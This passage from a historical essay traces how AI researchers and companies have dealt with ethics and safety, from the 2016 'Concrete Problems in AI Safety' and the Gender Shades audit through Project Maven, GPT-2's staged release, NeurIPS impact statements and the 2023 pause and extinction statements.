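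"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising influence, so that the robot would avoid situations in which it could easily do damage. One existing measure, "empowerment", captures how much information a machine's possible actions carry about its possible future surroundings. But a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses offers only two choices, to press or not to press, so it would count as just one bit despite the damage it could do.

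None of these proposals solved the problem, but experiments might show whether each was wrong. Amodei and colleagues suggested an experiment that any machine learning group could run, using a simulated room with a block to move and many vases. The experimenter would rearrange the vases each time and see whether the machine learned to avoid them without being explicitly told to.

Wiener had made the same general point in 1960 with his bottle factory, but the 2016 list turned it into problems that a doctoral student could work on. Researchers at DeepMind soon built simple test environments for several of them. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated figure to do a backflip using about 900 answers from a person who was repeatedly shown two short clips and asked which looked better. Companies later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make chatbots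 follow instructions. This was a success for safety research, but because the method also improves products, later work on it is poor evidence of concern about safety.

Amodei and colleagues' list of five problems covered only accidents. They said they supported work on privacy and fairness but left it to others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real cases and looked for aspects of the harm that existing frameworks did not adequately address. Fairness researchers were already studying many such cases.

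### From fairness workshops to FAccT

The fairness researchers had started organising first, with a 2014 workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at NIPS that they repeated in the following years. In February 2018 they started a separate conference at New York University's law school. FAT* (2018), the organisers' announcement, gave the expected attendance as more than 450, and the programme drew on computer science, statistics, social science and law. In 2019 the conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, and in 2020 it became ACM FAccT.

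In computer science, conference papers count towards jobs and promotions much as journal articles do in other fields, so a conference with published proceedings meant that a young researcher could now build a career on studying the harm that algorithms do. But the people who developed the algorithms could go to other conferences and ignore this one.

### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known paper from the first conference tested programs, already on sale, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that face-detection software worked poorly on her. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its version as Face++.

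Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, began with two existing collections of test photographs. About 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin, so a program could get a high overall score while failing on everyone else. They then assembled their own collection of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments had many women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru divided into lighter and darker halves. These were the error rates in spring 2017:

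| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the photographs but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the mistakes. Poor image quality might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African portraits alone, which had good resolution and consistent lighting. The gap remained in those portraits, where Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women.

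Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017, before publication. All three released new versions within about six months. Microsoft announced that it had cut its error rates for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. According to Fortune (2018), Megvii did not comment publicly on whether it would improve its program. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, depending on the company, though IBM's was still about 17%. They also tested Amazon's program, which the first audit had left out, and found an error rate of 31% for the same group. Amazon's higher error rate suggests that the publicity caused the other companies' improvement, although nobody had measured Amazon's earlier performance.

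The improvement was also narrow, perhaps because companies fix only what outsiders test. *Saving Face* (2020) reported that Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been publicly audited by then, had almost closed the gap in classifying gender, but large gaps remained in other tasks. Clarifai, a smaller company, still had a 19-point gap in classifying gender.

More accurate facial recognition software can also do more harm, if the harm comes from surveillance. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police. Microsoft later withdrew gender classification. In *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, Buolamwini's own organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, attributes the companies' commitments to the murder and to growing opposition to surveillance, so the audit was at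 most one cause among several. Researchers still build on the audit. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, studied gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI.

Gebru had tested her own employer's product and published the result, apparently without repercussions, but her next employer later reacted differently to a critical paper.

### The wave of principles

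On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, an organisation for agreeing on good practice. Its founders included LeCun, Horvitz, Rossi and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind, 2016), who had all signed the open letter the year before. The companies also brought in charities and universities as partners.

The human rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2020, writing that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's review of its first ten years, lists practical work such as a database of more than 1,000 AI failures, and recommendations on how to treat the workers who label data, which Google DeepMind adopted. Until 2026, when PAI announced an annual report on whether such actions produce results, it had little systematic evidence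 with which to answer Access Now.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference at Asilomar, where most of the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The organisers surveyed the participants in advance, had small groups rewrite the draft principles and then polled everyone. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). At least 1,200 AI and robotics researchers later signed them.

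The 2009 panel had recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, strict controls on systems that improve themselves, and cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety. This is a large shift in what prominent researchers would publicly endorse, but the two groups contained different people, and the institute had chosen the second group.

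Signatories also disagreed in ways their signatures did not show. One principle says that researchers should not assume any upper limit on what AI might do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist, but he said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a review from ETH Zurich, found 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions 9, and professional associations and scientific societies 7. Only one of the 84 was addressed specifically to researchers.

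Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Documents that shared a principle sometimes differed on how to put it into practice. On transparency, for example, data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions, so a company could endorse transparency without letting outsiders inspect anything.

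### Ethics washing

Jobin and colleagues noted the suspicion that companies used voluntary principles to avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made a similar accusation, calling the group's April 2019 ethics guidelines "ethics washing". He said he had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, the group, in which industry was heavily represented, removed the term "red lines" and softened the list.

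Defenders of principles could reply that a public promise is useful even if it was made insincerely. An employee who objects to a project can quote the promise to a manager, and a journalist can ask whether the company has kept it. Access Now took an intermediate view when it joined the Partnership, writing that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and also needed binding safeguards.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

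In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find vehicles, people and other objects in video from drones. Google supplied some of the software. Most of its employees learned this in early 2018, and about 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and publish a policy against building technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

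The employees got much of what they wanted. In early June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out several applications, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would be compatible with its principles.

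This partly supports the defence of principles. Employees forced Google to write the pledge, which then seems to have affected a much larger decision. The employees had power because skilled engineers were hard to replace and Google earned little from Maven. They didn't stop the project, which continued with other contractors.

In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis, by then the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out weapons.

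On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work") (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC investigation, reports that the contract lets the government use Google's models for any lawful purpose. The contract excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where they lack appropriate human oversight and control.

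A Google director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October the engineer Sofia Liguori and the researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned from Google DeepMind. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Liguori objected to the company's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, emphasised that she left over existing contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse. Google answered that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles and gives employees safe ways to raise concerns. Liguori said that people there were afraid of retaliation, and that in principle she could never criticise the company in her lifetime.

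Alex Turner, another researcher who left, had tried to prevent the agreement. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how Turner appealed to Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior researchers, and eventually messaged the chief executive directly. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but it later signed the agreement. According to Turner, Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

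Many researchers have said in surveys that they would refuse some kinds of military work, and some people have resigned over it. Those who resigned had less influence than the protesters of 2018 because Google had already removed the promise they could have quoted, and its main competitors had signed similar contracts. The competitors' contracts meant that Google had more to lose by refusing and unhappy employees had fewer places to go.

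### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's founders had set it up to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. In February 2019, it published only a small version of GPT-2, a program that could continue a sentence or two of text with several plausible paragraphs. Its staff feared that people would use the program to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months.

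| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI described the delay as an experiment that would give people time to study the smaller models, work on ways of detecting machine-written text and discuss what researchers should publish. OpenAI shared the larger models early with a few outside groups. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute in California, found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

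Many researchers were unimpressed. Some, including Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Academics also complained that they couldn't check results without access to the model. The delay could work only if nobody else built the same thing. In August 2019 two graduate students from Brown University published their own version of the full model, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing time.

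When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics could take this as proof that they were right, while OpenAI could say the delay had given everyone time to prepare. Nobody could tell which was true, because nobody knew what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

The practice continued in a different form. In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a service that ran on OpenAI's own computers, which let the company charge for use and cut off people who abused the model. In 2023 OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing safety and competition. Most of the leading American companies now keep their strongest models on their own servers, though in 2025 OpenAI released two smaller models for anyone to download. The Partnership on AI published recommendations in 2021 on how to release research responsibly,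 and Meta cited them when it released a large language model in 2022. Some conferences began asking authors about the consequences of their papers.

In the GPT-2 case, a few people at one laboratory could act on their concern without anyone's permission, and other researchers criticised and mocked them for the decision. The later secrecy is harder to interpret, because by then laboratories had both safety and commercial reasons for it.

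### Timnit Gebru and the corporate ethics teams

Gebru moved from Microsoft to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 the two wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others, arguing that large language models used a great deal of energy, learned prejudice from unchecked text, and produced fluent sentences that readers would mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was building such models and had begun using them in its search engine.

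Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions, including that they tell her who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if they refused. At the start of December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had gone through internal review too late and ignored recent work on reducing the problems it described.

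Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused and promised a review, but Gebru did not return. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The FAccT conference published the paper in March and suspended Google's sponsorship.

The protest was comparable in size to the one over Maven, but it failed to reverse the decision. The Maven protesters had asked Google in 2018 to give up a small contract, whereas Gebru's supporters wanted it to tolerate criticism of a technology that was becoming central to its business. Her case also exposed a weakness of ethics teams inside companies. Their members know a lot about the company's systems, but the managers who want to sell those systems can decide what the team publishes and whether it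 exists.

Other companies soon made use of that power:

- In September 2022 Meta closed a team that had reviewed products for possible harm to society.
- In November 2022 Twitter, which Musk had just bought, dismissed most of its team on machine learning ethics.
- In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which had once had about 30 members, while it was adding OpenAI's technology to its products.
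- In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

These cuts don't prove that the companies had stopped caring about ethics. Technology companies were laying off many kinds of employees at the time, Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and Meta said its specialists would be more useful among the people building products. But a specialist who reports to a product manager is in a weak position to delay the product. In December 2021 Gebru founded an independent research institute with money from charitable foundations. Its researchers can publish without a technology company's permission, but they have no say over what Google releases.

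## 2020 to 2022: Conferences ask authors to state the consequences of their work

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS), one of the field's largest, began requiring all authors to write about how their research might affect society. The rule applied to thousands of researchers who had never signed an open letter, so their responses are unusually good evidence of how much ordinary researchers cared about those effects.

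### A proposal to change peer review

The idea came from outside NeurIPS. In March 2018 Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and 11 other computer scientists published a blog post about peer review, the process in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. They complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harm, and compared this to medical researchers describing a treatment without mentioning its side effects. They later reissued the post as *It’s Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021).

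They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and support the discussion with citations. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. Reviewers could start without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

For example, researchers seeking a grant to develop robots that look after elderly people at home would normally explain that robots reduce costs and spare workers from repetitive tasks. Under the proposal, they would also have to discuss the more than one million Americans who work in home health care, and what policies or further research might make up for the lost jobs. Reviewers would reject an application that left this out.

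Hecht and colleagues thought conference reviewers should not reject a paper because the research would do more harm than good, provided that the authors disclosed the harm. They were stricter about grants, since they saw no reason for taxpayers to fund research that would hurt them. Their most radical suggestion, which a conference could not carry out, was that repeatedly choosing antisocial projects should make it harder to get a job or tenure, as plagiarism does.

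### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

NeurIPS adopted a milder version two years later. The forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* reproduces the new wording. Authors had to describe the "potential broader impact of their work", including ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and to cover both positive and negative outcomes. This broader impact statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it was not applicable if their paper was very theoretical.

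The organisers would not reject a paper solely for a poor statement. But they also introduced an ethics review, and warned that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* that the usual reviewers would judge only the technical contribution. A paper flagged for ethical concerns would also need approval from a second group of reviewers with expertise in ethics and machine learning.

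Authors had some reason to be confused. Littman said the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, which reviewers do not see, yet the organisers also asked reviewers to check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately.

The organisers sent flagged papers to the ethics advisers only if the technical reviews were strong, which left 13 of more than 9,400 submissions. The technical reviewers, the area chairs who supervised them and the programme chairs took part in the final assessment. They rejected four papers and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets, as Prunkl and colleagues report. These numbers don't show how many submissions raised ethical problems, because the advisers never saw papers that were going to be rejected on technical grounds.

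### What authors wrote

The best evidence on compliance comes from *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), which collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. To count the authors who opted out, the researchers read every statement of 60 words or fewer and assumed that anything longer was a real attempt. They classified 185 statements (10%) as opt-outs, although 45 of these were judgement calls.

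The field of research made a large difference:

| Field | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Even among theory papers, three-quarters included some kind of statement, although the organisers had told theorists that they needn't write one. But some applied researchers wrote little. Statements in papers on computer vision, the field that produces facial recognition, averaged 166 words, compared with 265 in papers on health.

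Opt-out rates varied less by employer than by field. The rate was 11% for papers written entirely by academics, 7% for those written entirely by company researchers and 9% for collaborations, but only eight company papers opted out, so the difference may be chance. Papers from American institutions had longer statements than papers from Chinese ones, at 182 words against 135. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics might explain this, but so might the difficulty of writing in English.

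They also counted words to see whether authors favoured good news. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". The measure is crude because an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using a synonym of "positive".

Priyanka Nanayakkara and two colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents by theme. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19% and the environment in 10%. These themes include concerns of both ethics researchers and safety researchers. Labour came up in only 6%, although Ng and LeCun had readily discussed jobs in 2015. Some authors discussed only benefits, and others wrote that their work had no negative consequences.

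The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won one of the conference's best paper awards. The statement discussed how people might misuse the model, how fairly the model treated different groups and how much energy it used. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, and few university groups could have spared anyone to do the same.

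### What authors thought of the rule

Two researchers at the Canadian company Element AI surveyed authors about stating the broader impact of their work (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*). They distributed an anonymous questionnaire through email lists, Slack channels and social media, and received 50 replies, 37 from people who had submitted to NeurIPS. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

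Most authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. About 84% wrote it without help from anyone outside the team. More than three-quarters believed the statement had no effect on the decision about their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. Forty-four percent of respondents thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, and 56% disagreed.

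Some supporters said the requirement made researchers reflect on their work. Other researchers felt unqualified, or resented an addition to an already heavy workload. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels". Another predicted that authors would copy from previous years' papers. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents wanted examples of good statements.

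An hour or two is not much time to consider the consequences of a project that may have taken a year. But authors had little reason to spend longer if they expected nobody to take what they wrote into account. The survey results therefore reflect the authors' incentives as much as their attitudes.

### The checklist that replaced the statement

NeurIPS required the separate statement for only one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), the 2021 programme chairs explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. The chairs had considered the survey of the previous year's authors and the discussion at a workshop on broader impacts.

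The new checklist covered reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and possible negative effects on society. Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" to each question and could add a short justification. Answering "no" was not a reason for rejection. The chairs told reviewers to reward authors for being open about the limitations and possible harms of their work. In separate ethics guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) asked authors to consider, for example, whether their data identified individuals or contained bias against protected groups.

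Authors could now discuss negative effects anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page to discuss social impact, though authors could use it for more experiments instead.

Many authors stopped writing about social impact once they no longer had to. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. The year before, about 90% of papers had at least attempted one. A keyword search can miss discussions, but the researchers read a dozen of the papers it had not flagged and found none.

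The drop suggests that most authors in 2020 wrote their statements because they had to. But a third still wrote something when it was optional. Hecht and colleagues had said in 2018 that papers "almost never" considered negative impacts, so if they were right, a third was a considerable increase.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 discussions. One team, which planned to use its method with hospitals, warned about an attack that could expose private patient data and listed technical settings a hospital could use to reduce the risk, such as a deeper network. Another team wrote that its algorithm might help people identify minorities and discriminate against them. It said the method must not be used for anything harmful, but did not explain who should prevent such use, or how.

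The second kind of answer was much more common. Only 26 of the 231 discussions (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and the authors had done something about it themselves in just five (2.2%). Many authors blamed malicious users or biased data, or left the problem to practitioners and future research. Some argued that their paper added no danger beyond that of their subfield, but this can be true of every paper in a subfield whose combined effects are serious.

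### How ethics review worked in practice

NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in 2021. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) call the process "educational, not prohibitive". They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to each flagged paper, whether or not it was likely to be accepted. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. In the main track, the chairs accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, all of which the authors met, and rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

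Whether a paper was flagged for ethics review depended largely on who reviewed it. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. This was still more agreement than expected by chance, since random flagging would probably have put at most one paper on both lists.

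Some reviewers flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others failed to flag papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The chairs found some of these papers late in the process by searching for the datasets' names. The ethics reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper had an ethical problem and whether its authors had acknowledged it.

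Liu and colleagues examined the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. In two-thirds of the reviews, reviewers recommended adding something, usually more discussion or documentation, and in only 6% they recommended removing something. In about half, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked them to reduce it. Authors who replied always accepted at least some of the suggestions. The reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public, though, so this sample of authors may be unusually cooperative.

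Many more papers received ethical advice than in 2020, but a paper was still very unlikely to be rejected over ethics. The purpose of ethics review had hardly changed by 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, described it as making authors and reviewers more aware of ethics and, through that, improving how research is conducted.

### Other conferences and later rules

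Researchers in language processing made similar changes at the same time. Their main society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), adopted the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics in March 2020. EMNLP 2020 was the first ACL conference to refer to the code in its call for papers, according to a report on the ethics review at NAACL, the society's North American conference. The organisers of NAACL 2021 also wanted mainly to teach, and accepted that they could not predict and prevent every harm.

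In December 2021 ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared reviewing service, merged its separate ethics and reproducibility checklists into one (*Arr Changes December*, 2021). Authors had to complete the new checklist for a paper to appear at NAACL 2022 (NAACL, *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*). The main language conferences also began requiring a section on limitations in 2022. Limitations are easier to describe than effects on society, because authors usually know where their own method fails.

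NeurIPS adopted a full code of ethics in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it rejected without review any paper that lacked the checklist. The checklist now included a question on whether authors had discussed both positive and negative effects on society, which they could still answer with "no" or "n/a". The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors to follow its code of ethics and encourages them to add an ethics statement.

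The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) kept the requirement closest to the original. Its instructions for 2024 and 2025 required an impact statement in every paper, but they also supplied a standard sentence that authors with nothing particular to report could copy word for word. It says that the work may have many consequences for society but that none needs highlighting. Many authors copied it. Critics had predicted this kind of boilerplate in 2020, but it also meant that theorists didn't have to invent consequences for their work.

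The large conferences have kept some form of ethical requirement through several changes of organisers. This is a real change from 2014, but the minimum required of authors has become very small.

### Objections to the requirement

Many authors objected that they could not know how other people would use their work, since a better training algorithm might end up in a cancer detector or a weapon. Hecht and colleagues answered that researchers already make uncertain predictions when they promise benefits, so they should put the same effort into predicting harms. They added that some consequences are obvious well in advance, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on drivers' jobs.

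This is a good reply to an author who claims that a method will help doctors, but a weaker one to a mathematician who promises no application. Predictions may also be too general to be useful, since the authors in 2021 kept naming the same few dangers, such as fake videos and surveillance.

A related complaint is that computer scientists have no training in predicting social effects. Prunkl and colleagues took this seriously and compared the rule to asking social scientists whether a concept such as fairness is computationally feasible. They worried that a quick paragraph might trivialise a difficult subject and give readers a false sense of security, and they suggested better guidance, prizes for good statements and access to experts. Some evidence supports access to experts. In the British experiment with nanoscientists, the applicants who considered larger impacts had brought in specialists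 from other disciplines.

Hecht and colleagues expected and discouraged boilerplate, but thought that even boilerplate would be better than no statement. That was plausible in 2018, when a standard paragraph might at least have mentioned a known danger. A standard sentence that mentions no danger is hardly better than no statement, and it may let authors feel they have dealt with the question.

The rules also demand more of some researchers than others. Applied researchers have more to explain than theorists, and a company like OpenAI can assign staff to the task. But a company may not want its researchers to publish a list of its product's dangers. Hecht and colleagues conceded that some papers would bear an unfair share of the work while the field developed standards, and expected some of their own to be among them. They considered this burden minimal compared with the benefits. They were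 probably right about the impact statement, which took most authors an hour or two. Ethics review is more serious because it can prevent a paper from being published, and in 2021 the reviewers chose papers for it inconsistently.

### Whether the research itself changed

A few papers changed. Some authors removed datasets in 2020, and others met the conditions the chairs set in 2021. After an ethics reviewer objected to a withdrawn collection of images, one team agreed to replace it and said it had used the collection only because an earlier paper had. This is a modest but useful result, because bad data can spread from one paper to the next.

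Checklists may also improve papers in other ways. In 2024 NeurIPS let authors try an AI assistant that compared their papers with their checklist answers. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and in a follow-up survey about 70% of respondents said they would revise their paper or their answers. But the organisers also found that made-up justifications could get better scores from the assistant. The experiment covered the whole checklist, so it is weak evidence on whether anyone thought harder about social impact.

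The main weakness of all these rules is that they take effect when the research is already finished. By then authors can add a warning or drop a dataset but can hardly choose a different project. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that computer scientists usually think about undesirable outcomes in hindsight, for instance when a conference asks for an ethics statement, and that this is too late to change course.

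The Stanford board that reviews grant proposals was designed to avoid this problem, since researchers must satisfy it before they receive any money. In its first year, 58% of the researchers surveyed said the process had influenced the design of their project. These were self-reports, and the researchers may have wanted to please colleagues who controlled their funding. Even so, this is a much larger effect than anyone has found for a conference checklist, although few AI projects have to pass such a board.

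## 2023 to 2025: Leading researchers warn of extinction, and others dissent

Conference rules had asked authors to consider the consequences of individual papers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of the field's most cited researchers began to doubt the direction of the whole field. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio warned that AI might cause human extinction. Many researchers had dismissed Hawking and Musk as outsiders, but they could not dismiss Hinton and Bengio on those grounds. LeCun replied that the idea was ridiculous.

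### The pause letter

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild open letter of 2015, published a much more demanding one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important company, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

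OpenAI had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems. The signatories answered, "That point is now." They did not want to stop AI research in general. Only a few companies were training models of that size, so most of the researchers who signed were asking for limits on other people's work.

Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 early signatories of the pause letter, including Bengio and Russell as well as Musk and Wozniak, and the total eventually reached 31,810. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that some of the first names were fake, including LeCun's and Chinese president Xi Jinping's. The institute then began verifying signatures. Because anyone could sign, the total is weak evidence of researchers' views.

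No leading company announced a pause. In April Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have nearly done what the signatories wanted, for its own reasons. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July.

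Governments reacted more than the companies did. Within six months of the letter, seven companies had promised the White House they would test their models before release, and Britain was preparing the first international summit on AI safety. The letter probably helped prompt this, but politicians' own use of ChatGPT may have as well.

### Why researchers signed

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories what they had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 people, mainly the first hundred signatories with public addresses and others connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

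Almost no respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others hoped to alert regulators. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

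The respondents were mostly worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some were angry about the treatment of low-paid workers who label data and moderate content. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, raised Wiener's old problem of machines that pursue their objectives too literally. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction. He thought even a 1% chance was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

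Kuipers, who had found Weizenbaum's warnings important but shrill in 1976, was also interviewed. He expected the companies to keep going because none trusted the others to stop, though he did not think they wanted to destroy the world.

Struckman and Kupiec heard back from only about a quarter of the people they emailed, and their sample did not include people who had refused to sign. But the study is good evidence that not every signature was a prediction of catastrophe. These researchers shared the belief that companies were releasing AI too fast.

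### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that avoided this ambiguity. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no proposal, so supporters and opponents of a pause could both sign it. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories on the first day.

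Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed, as did Sutskever, Legg, Barto and Norvig. Horvitz, whose AAAI panel had doubted in 2009 that people would lose control of AI, signed too.

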